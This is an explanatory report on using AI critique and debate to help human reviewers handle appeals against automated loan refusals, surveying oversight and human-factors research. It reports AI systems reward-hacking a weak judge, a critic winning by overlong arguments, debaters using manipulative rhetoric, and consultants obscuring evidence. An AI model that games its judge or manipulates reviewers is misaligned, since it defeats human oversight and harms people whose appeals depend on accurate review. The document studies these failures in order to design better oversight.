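### Criticism that a human reviewer can check

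The best evidence that AI criticism helps a human reviewer comes from Saunders et al. and McAleese et al., who gave people written critiques and measured which flaws those people found. Both studies used planted flaws in summaries and short programs, and neither involved a person affected by a decision. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale (2026)* offers weaker support from a large scientific conference, where survey respondents found AI reviews helpful and preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, but complained that they were too long and didn't separate important problems from minor ones.

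The evidence so far indicates that confessions are fairly accurate, but it doesn't show that they help reviewers make better decisions. The written bias analysis improves the model's own choices, though a reviewer who reads it could still be misled, as the cases of fake authority suggest. Rerunning a decision with changed facts or without past cases can reveal what influenced it, but the studies that did this didn't test whether human reviewers then corrected more mistakes.

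*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a format that would suit appeals. A critic must attach evidence to each criticism, and the criticism counts only if someone can confirm it within a fixed budget of effort. In Marta's case, the criticism would be that the debt total includes a loan that has ended, and the evidence would be the closing statement and the matching line in her file. A clerk could confirm this in a minute. A remark that Jonas's income might rise would not count without a supporting document, such as his new contract.

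The format also lets a critic object that nobody can verify an answer because a step or assumption is missing. A bare "affordability: fail" would draw that objection. But a critic still can't attach evidence it has never seen, so the reviewer has to ask the applicant as well as the model. McAleese and colleagues add that a single critique may be much weaker than a multi-turn procedure such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers.

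## Experiments with two AI systems arguing before a judge

When a system lists the weaknesses of a decision, it usually gets no reply, so the reviewer has to work out alone which points are valid. In debate, a second system argues back. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

### How a debate works

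Two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge, usually a person, decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If the first system had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, it would have lost, because switching arguments counts as admitting defeat. This rule keeps debates short, since the judge follows only one line of argument.

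The procedure rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. The reasoning is clearest for long calculations. Suppose the bank estimates Marta's living costs from 400 card payments and gets a total that is too high. An opposing system asks for separate totals for the first 200 payments and the last 200, and says which one is wrong. The bank's system then splits that half in two, and the two systems repeat these steps. After at most nine rounds they are arguing about a single payment, which a clerk can look up. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers.

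"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

### A debate about Marta's loan

In an appeal, a bank could have one system defend the refusal and another argue for the appellant, with a human reviewer as the judge. In Marta's case, the defending system might say, "Her debt payments are 1,500 euros a month, half her income, and our limit is 40 percent." Her advocate replies, "That total includes 450 euros for a car loan she paid off in the spring. The lender's closing statement is attached." The defending system answers, "The credit bureau still lists the loan as open." The advocate responds, "The bureau last updated that entry in February, before her final payment." The reviewer then only has to compare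 the date of the bureau's last update with the date of her final payment.

The rule against switching prevents the defending system from falling back on its paragraph about responsible lending, because that would abandon its claim about the figures. The rule also makes things difficult for Marta, who has a second argument, that a fair lending rule overrides the bank's policy. The bank could hold a separate debate on each argument so that she doesn't give up one by raising the other.

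Jonas's file is accurate, so his advocate would have much less to say about the figures. The advocate could only suggest that something might be wrong, and the defending system could answer with a current statement for every debt.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Splitting a calculation in half only works if the opposing system knows which half contains the error. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They devised rules against several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could question a saved copy of its opponent about what an ambiguous earlier statement had meant. But they had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a few wrong steps that neither side can identify. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance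 of being wrong.

Suppose the bank put 4 of Marta's 400 card payments in the wrong category. Her advocate knows that the total is too high, because she manages to save money every month, but can't find the mistakes. If the reviewer checks ten payments at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Nine times out of ten, the reviewer will see ten correct entries, just as they would if the total were right. Even when the calculation is correct, an opponent can always insist that it contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and that these would be hard to tell from honest arguments.

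*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different roles for the two systems. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low. They argue about that smaller claim in the same way until they reach a claim the judge can check. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. With the bank's system as the prover, the refusal would no longer stand merely because Marta's advocate couldn't find the four misplaced payments.

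The disadvantage is that some correct arguments also lose. If an argument depends on 100 independent steps all being correct, and the estimator gives each step a probability of 0.99, the whole argument holds with a probability of about 0.37. At 0.999 per step, the probability is about 0.90. Few people could tell which estimate is better, yet the verdict depends on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't affect the conclusion much. They consider rejecting unstable arguments the safe option.

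In an appeal, this caution favors the side that doesn't have to prove its case. If the bank is the prover, it loses when it can't robustly support a refusal. If Marta is the prover, she could lose a correct appeal because it depends on many uncertain steps. The guarantee is purely mathematical, and the paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

Most experiments use looser debates without these roles. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines such debates as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

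### Debate and consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. So is a clerk who asks the bank's system why it refused Marta. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which many judges chose the wrong answer because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

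*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had AI judges answer questions from nine collections with help from models that were usually stronger. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But debate had a clear advantage over letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the advantage was small or absent.

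They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge was then as likely to believe the consultant when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. When the first debater in a debate chose its answer instead, the judge did slightly worse than with the consultant if the choice was correct, but much better if it was wrong. This trade-off favors an appellant with a strong case, because the original decision is then the wrong choice.

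### People as judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The AI systems had reference sources to cite.

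Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again.

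| Study | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise of 16 points in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because the group began well below 50 percent and would also have improved by tossing a coin after the debate. The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and with so few people, 57.6 percent isn't clearly better than chance. The study by Rahman and colleagues is stronger evidence, because its 448 debates started from 63 percent accuracy. In that study, debate most clearly helped people with mainstream views. The skeptics also did better with debate than with consultancy, but that difference could have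 been chance.

Consultancy is also a weak opponent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The figures in the COVID-19 study make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Judges ended up right in about 84 percent of sessions with a correct consultant and 37 percent of sessions with a wrong one. If *r* is the share of cases in which the consultant is right, the judge's accuracy is roughly

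0.84*r* + 0.37(1 − *r*)

This reaches debate's 70 percent when *r* is about 0.70. A consultant that is right more often than that would lead to better verdicts overall than debate, even if people trusted it no more than they trusted this one.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for appeals, however. Suppose the bank's system always defends its refusals and 20 percent of the appealed ones are wrong. The formula gives an accuracy of about 75 percent, higher than debate's 70 percent, but only 37 percent of wrongly refused applicants would win their appeals. If debate were equally accurate for correct and wrong refusals, 70 percent of these applicants would win, but the judge would also overturn 30 percent of correct refusals, compared with 16 percent under consultancy.

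### Several judges and their confidence

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also combined the individual answers of several people who had read a debate into group votes. With a simple vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

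Voting helps if people make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

Discussion didn't improve accuracy. People in the groups that talked after the debate were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. A bank that wants three opinions on a difficult appeal could therefore collect them separately, which is also easier to organise.

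Confidence alone also helped identify correct judgments. People who had read a debate were right in 61.3 percent of all judgments, and in 74.0 percent of those where they stated a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A bank that can't afford three reviewers for every appeal could add the other two only when the first is unsure.

### AI systems as judges

A bank might prefer to have an AI system judge the debate as well. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, this worked for some models but not others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could have been chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

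The researchers also gave some models false beliefs about the topics through their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent after it. With a consultant, a similarly instructed version improved from 11 to 21 percent. A bank's model might likewise follow a mistaken instruction more often after both sides have argued. However, the instructions in the experiment were artificial, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved despite them.

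Discussion sometimes made panels of AI judges less accurate, a problem related to single AI judges' tendency to change verdicts under pressure. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent after they discussed the debate. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, judges who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than judges who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent through discussion. Those judges also had different assigned personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason.

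Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a problem in programming, mathematics or logic, and a critic from the same family chose whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. On logic puzzles, debate raised the judge's accuracy by about 11 points over consultancy when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, and by a similar amount when Claude Opus 4.5 judged those of Opus 4.6. Debate made no clear difference with the weakest pair, a large and a very small Qwen model.

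Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge was capable enough to check the critic's points. The weakest judges mostly summarised the arguments, and made simple arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check something. Stronger judges also relied heavily on the critic. In one pairing of Qwen models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably just accepting the critic's conclusions, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

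Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. On the logic puzzles, removing all the rebuttals reduced the judge's score (out of 1) only from 0.91 to 0.90 for the Gemini pair and from 0.77 to 0.76 for the Claude pair. In Marta's debate, the advocate's first statement contains the decisive point about the car loan. But the defending system's reply about the credit bureau was a reasonable objection, and without a second turn, nobody would have mentioned the date of the entry. The logic puzzles had no outside records to argue about, so we can't tell from them how much rebuttals help when new documents arrive.

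### Style and speaking order

A judge can also side with a debater for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The participants read only what the two AI debaters told them about the story, not the story itself. In most debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a particular bias. That side might return to an early piece of information to anchor the reader's view, make its arguments longer, use professional jargon, or include logical fallacies. It accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

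On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59 percent of the time if it used such a style. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study therefore doesn't establish which style a bank should worry about most.

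The figure may also overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Before the study, Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the style and none moved away. Otherwise, they wrote a new version. Someone who has an AI write many drafts of an appeal and sends the one that persuades another AI would be doing much the same thing.

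Speaking order made a larger difference. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. Such an effect would be a serious problem for appeals, where the bank's reasons come first. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write each round at the same time and showing the arguments in both orders, a method a bank could easily copy.

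Noticing the manipulation seemed to help. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a manipulative style chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave only other reasons. The people who cited physical evidence may have been more careful readers who would have done better anyway, so this doesn't prove that telling reviewers to look for it would work. But it would be easy to try, and in Marta's case it would direct them to the closing statement.

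### Training systems to debate

In nearly all of these tests, researchers instructed existing models to debate. The original proposal was to train them, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, they also trained a version without a critic.

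Without the critic, the model soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its scores from the judge kept rising while its real accuracy fell, a problem known as reward hacking. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained with the correct answers. The gain was modest, but the researchers considered it more important that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards.

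In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing much longer criticisms, and it won almost every debate whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they left less room for a complicated objection. If a company trained an advocate on the appeals the advocate had won, it could likewise learn to win by exhausting the reviewer. Short word limits for both sides seem sensible even without such training.

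### What the debaters have to know

Debate may work mainly by giving the judge information they lack, which would help explain why these results differ. The program that recognised digits had no access to the image, and the people judging claims about COVID-19 didn't have the debaters' sources. By contrast, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind, notes that if the debaters have no additional information, debate doesn't significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly. Carro and colleagues give a similar reason for their mixed results with AI judges, which had probably learned most of the facts in training and so had little to gain from debate.

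It isn't enough for the debaters to know more than the judge, though. The debaters in the detective study had read the whole story and the participants hadn't, yet the participants were right only about half the time. The evidence in those stories could be interpreted in more than one way, and the participants couldn't check what the debaters left out. The judge needs a claim they can verify, such as the date of an entry in a credit record. Before relying on debate for a new kind of case, an earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends testing whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge uses the criticism to check the answer or just accepts it.

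A reviewer with a two-page file and Marta's closing statement would probably gain little from a debate, because reading both takes a few minutes. If the file has 300 pages, an advocate that has read them all can point to the one that matters. A bank could also give the advocate a tool that the reviewer doesn't have time to use. For example, Jonas's score was just below the threshold, so the advocate could run his file through other equally good models and report how many would approve him. The reviewer could check that result, which makes it more useful than a better-written version of his complaint.

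### From test questions to appeals

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure whether debate works. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual solution, which is to test whether an AI system can help non-experts do as well as experts. Many appeals don't fit this design because they depend on a missing fact that no expert could work out from the file. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. If Marta hadn't sent her closing statement, her advocate could have argued only that credit records are sometimes out of date. An advocate therefore has to be able to question the appellant before the debate starts, and none of these experiments included an appellant.

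In a dispute about rules, an advocate can show that a fair lending rule exists and that the bank overlooked it, and the reviewer can check both. But there is no agreed answer on whether the rule should outweigh the bank's debt limit, so the reviewer can't be scored on that question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), one of the first successful tests with human judges, warned that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions. Its judges also began with no strong opinion, whereas a bank's reviewer usually knows that the bank has already said no. A graph of the arguments would at least record which considerations the reviewer accepted.

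Fixed roles add another problem, since one system may have to defend a hopeless position. The bank's system has to do this in Marta's case once the closing statement turns out to be genuine, and Jonas's advocate probably has to in his. Models don't always argue such positions well. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people who couldn't program judged debates about code. The researchers dropped it chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wouldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Carro and colleagues required each of their newer debaters to keep to one consistent position because they saw a risk that the debaters would drift towards a shared one.

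An advocate that argues well for a hopeless case could win Jonas a loan he can't repay, whereas one that argues badly may do no harm, because the reviewer will still reach the right verdict. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the solution if it found nothing wrong. A commenter on their post objected that this is a more elaborate way of grading rather than a real debate. That may be good enough for an appeal, provided the advocate doesn't concede too early. The risk is greatest if the advocate runs on the same model that made the decision, because it may repeat the mistake and tell the reviewer that both sides agree.

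The bank could let the advocate concede particular facts but require it to present every ground the appellant has raised. Jonas's advocate would then tell the reviewer that it had checked his debts and found no error, and would also present his new employment contract.

None of these experiments took place in a real appeals process, and their judges ruled on quiz claims, puzzles and fictional crimes rather than real people's cases. A bank could run a first trial on closed appeals that independent reviewers had decided again from scratch. In the trial, some reviewers would see only the file, others would also see the system's defence of the refusal, and others would see the file and a debate. The bank should then count the mistakes reviewers corrected separately from the correct decisions they overturned.

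## Studies of people who appeal and people who review

A trial like that would measure whether reviewers correct mistakes, whereas most studies of people who appeal measure how fair they find the process. Marta wants both a fair hearing and her loan, and a bank could easily give her the hearing and still refuse the loan.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision feel fairer

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal against automated social media moderation with having no appeal. None of the forms of appeal improved people's ratings of the decisions' fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their own feeling of control. This may be because people's written appeals disputed not only the decision itself but also the goal of moderating content, the use of automation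 and the inconsistency of the whole system, and reviewing one post again doesn't resolve those broader complaints.

Appeals had better results in a study about loans. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 people read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan. The story had 24 versions, which differed in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and how Kim could appeal. Some versions allowed no appeal. In others, Kim could send objections and new information to the same decision maker. In the rest, Kim could ask a new human reviewer to decide again from the original information.

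Explanations raised people's ratings of the information Kim received. Both kinds of appeal raised ratings of the procedure by about the same amount, and the employee's checks had no detectable effect on those ratings.

Part of the gain from appeals is almost automatic, because one of the seven questions averaged into the procedure score asked whether Kim could get the decision corrected. Appeals changed the answers to that question by far the most. Two other questions asked, on a scale from −3 to 3, whether Kim had a voice in the process and influence over the outcome.

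| Kim's options | Voice | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Objections and new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New human reviewer, same information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Every average is below zero, so even with an appeal, people tended to disagree that Kim had a voice or any influence.

Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso found in 2022 that people considered an appeal with new information fairer than other kinds, partly because it gave them a voice. Yurrita and colleagues think their results may differ from these because the earlier participants compared several processes, while theirs each saw only one. The 2022 study also found that the type of review and its speed mattered more to people than who carried it out.

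Participants weren't told whether Kim's refusal was a mistake, so their ratings can't show which kind of appeal would correct a mistake. In Marta's case, a new reviewer who used only the original information would see the same car loan and refuse her again, but participants rated that procedure about as highly as one that would have let her send the closing statement.

### Whether people value appeals for the mistakes they correct

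If people want appeals because appeals correct mistakes, they should want them more when a system makes more mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each person chose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly assigned features, including the share of qualified applicants each system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent). The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

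| Feature | Effect on choice |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | +28.5 points |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
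| Independent bias audit | +6.8 points |

The value of an appeal, meaning a review after a rejection, barely depended on the system's error rate. The results rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction between the systems with 10 and 30 percent error rates.

A rough calculation shows how much it might have changed. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 points was worth 28.5 points of choice, or about 1.4 for each point. An appeal that corrected half of all wrongful rejections would rescue 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. If people cared only about those rescues, the appeal should have gained about

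(15 − 5) × 1.4 = 14 points

People may not value every point equally, so 14 is only an approximation, but it is a long way from 3.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, for instance because it shows respect. The results could also have other explanations. The descriptions didn't say how well the review worked, and people may have trusted it less when the system made more mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing cost nothing.

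Participants paid little attention to what the human could do. Only a human who decides on the AI's suggestions can approve someone the AI would have rejected. Participants preferred this arrangement to one where the human sees only the applicants the AI has passed, but by just 3 points, and the preference didn't grow with the error rate. A bank therefore can't use satisfaction with its appeals process as evidence that the process corrects mistakes.

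### What appellants ask for

Interviews give a better idea of what people would do with an appeal. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. The interviews concerned a system that Amsterdam had designed to help find illegal holiday rentals but had not put into use. Participants read a letter saying that their city had found their home to be an illegal rental and that they could face a penalty of up to 21,750 euros. They then saw an information sheet with the factors behind the system's score, such as the street (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

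All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of factors didn't tell them. "There has to be a concrete reasoning behind it," one said. The factors' weights explained how the system arrived at a probability, but participants wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken and on what evidence.

Participants' next steps depended on their situation. Someone who had a licence could send it in, as Marta can send her closing statement. Someone who had never rented out the home had no document to prove it, and some participants began to question the system itself only in this situation. Those who knew little about AI mostly did not find details of how the system worked useful, while those with experience in AI fairness wanted to examine how developers had built it. One participant suggested putting the case first and the details of the system at the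 end, which would suit both groups.

People also asked for a conversation. Most of the interviewees preferred a human reviewer, because they thought an AI system couldn't change the outcome or deal with unclear cases. In the loan experiment, 47 of the 267 participants wanted applicants to be able to discuss the decision with a person. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study in four countries, found that people saw algorithmic decisions as less flexible and less compassionate. In *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), social media users were invited to propose their own appeal designs, and compassion was again a theme.

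Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that one reason people want a human reviewer is that they expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review, and participants valued interaction because it let them influence the reviewer as well as understand the decision. Influence is as useful to Jonas, who has no evidence, as it is to Marta, who does, so the preference for human contact doesn't show that it makes appeals more accurate.

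Many of the people interviewed about holiday rentals wanted help from a third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and might know of similar cases. Some also wanted to join others whom the system had flagged. Most would handle their own case alone but thought that challenging the system itself was more realistic as a group. A group can also notice patterns that a single case doesn't reveal. If thirty applicants could each prove, as Marta can, that a paid-off loan is still on file, together they could show that the bank's records are regularly out of date.

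Help matters most to people who are least able to appeal alone. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research with people applying for public services in the United States and India. Applicants needed an explanation of a denial before they could contest it, but an explanation wasn't enough for those who feared the consequences of complaining or had no access to legal knowledge. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) examined the experiences of activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users who had lost posts or accounts. The platforms' automated appeals had loopholes that left room for discrimination.

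The interviewees also agreed that correcting an AI system's mistakes shouldn't be their job. A few wanted compensation for the time it took. One proposed that the city contact people before sending any warning, so that it could discover a mistake while it still had only a suspicion.

None of these studies had people appeal against a language model's decision. A language model could provide much of the conversation participants asked for at low cost, at any hour and in their own language. But it could also apologise warmly to Marta and restate her argument better than she did without changing the refusal. Researchers testing such a system would have to count corrected decisions as well as ask people whether they felt heard.

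### Humans who decide and humans who supervise

In Kim's study, having a bank employee step in only when the system was unsure made no difference to how fair the procedure seemed, and some participants said that a human should make every final decision. In the study by Wang and colleagues, job seekers valued human involvement more than any other feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because their study specified who decides rather than who supervises.

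*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that asked 223 people about a city that identified illegal rentals either with an AI system alone or with a human and a system together. People considered the human and the system together more capable and better intentioned than the system alone. The more capable and principled they thought the decision maker was, the fairer they found the process.

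All of these results concern how people see human reviewers, not how well the reviewers do the job. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found many calls for human review. Few submissions considered whether human review would work for algorithmic decisions, even though existing review procedures were designed to catch human errors and biases.

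### Reviewers who answer what they know and otherwise defer

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. The result suggested that ordinary people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the AI conference AAAI, reanalysed the conversations and reached a less encouraging conclusion. On factual questions, people did best when they sent the model no messages. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Harder questions probably account for some of this, since they lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. But the pattern also fits people answering the questions they know and otherwise accepting what the model tells them.

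This strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone checking anything. Let *k* be the share of questions a person knows and *m* the model's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same on every kind of question. Together they get

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

right, which is *k*(1 − *m*) more than the model alone. If the person knows 20 percent of the answers and the model is right 70 percent of the time, the pair scores 76 percent. On yes-or-no questions, the person alone would score 60 percent by guessing the rest. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the gain shrinks to 1 point.

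A clerk who reviewed appeals this way would catch only the mistakes they could have spotted without reading the appeal. The clerk would miss the mistake about Marta's car loan, because nobody at the bank knows she has paid it off.

The pattern didn't appear for questions about long stories that people had no time to read. People couldn't already know the answers to those questions, so Recchia and colleagues think the strategy would have been useless. An appeal with a long case file may be more like those questions.

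### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment that gave people plenty of time to check GPT-4's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually, but not always, right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they did about 20 minutes of online research and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

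The participants were right 74 percent of the time without the list and 73 percent with it. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so even after doing their research, the participants were no more accurate than if they had copied its answers.

Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for those. Many took it as confirmation when they found nothing that contradicted the answer. One participant who couldn't resolve a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Similarly, a bank clerk might search Marta's file for a reason to doubt the refusal, find that every entry agrees with the total, and become more confident in a figure that is wrong.

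The list of questions may have failed because GPT-4 wasn't good at finding the weak points in its own answers. For the 12 answers it got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggested questions, on average, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The model is now old, and the topics were unfamiliar to most participants, so a newer system and an experienced loan officer might do better.

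A reviewer's own knowledge does seem to matter. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (a different Vaccaro from the moderation researcher) examined 106 experiments. People and an AI system together usually did better than either alone if the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the system alone if the system was better. A clerk who has Marta's closing statement knows something the system didn't when it refused her, which gives the clerk an advantage on that point.

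### Three ways to present a case

A system can give the reviewer a recommendation with reasons, set out the evidence without recommending anything, or leave the reviewer with the original file. The computer scientist Tim Miller, who worked with Lyons on the studies of appeals, proposed the second approach in 2023 and called it evaluative AI. The system provides evidence for and against each possible decision, and the reviewer considers them without a verdict to agree with. In Marta's case, it would list the 1,500 euros of recorded payments as evidence for refusal, and the closing statement and her repayment record as evidence for approval.

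An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes close to testing this. 192 people answered difficult two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, and half also read an argument for each answer. The table also includes the results of the main experiment, which used a different model and gave people more time to check.

| What people had | People right | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with GPT-3.5 | 69% | 75% |
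| Chat with GPT-3.5 and an argument for each answer | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, online research and GPT-4's list of questions | 73% | 75% |

People who only chatted with the model did clearly worse than the model. When people saw arguments for both answers, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. This weakly supports showing both sides, but it isn't a real test of evaluative AI, because people could still ask the model which answer it preferred. Neither experiment included a group that researched the questions without AI, so they don't show how reviewers would do with the file alone.

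None of the four arrangements did better than always accepting the model's output, and a reviewer who did that in an appeal would never overturn a refusal.

### Whether the reviewer should see the verdict first

Suppose 20 of 100 appealed refusals are wrong. A clerk who reads each file before seeing the system's verdict judges 80 percent of cases correctly, and the clerk's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The clerk will disagree with 16 of the 20 wrong refusals and 16 of the 80 right ones. Now suppose the clerk sees the verdict first and half the time accepts it without forming a view. The clerk will then disagree with only 8 of the wrong refusals and 8 of the right ones.

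| | File first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
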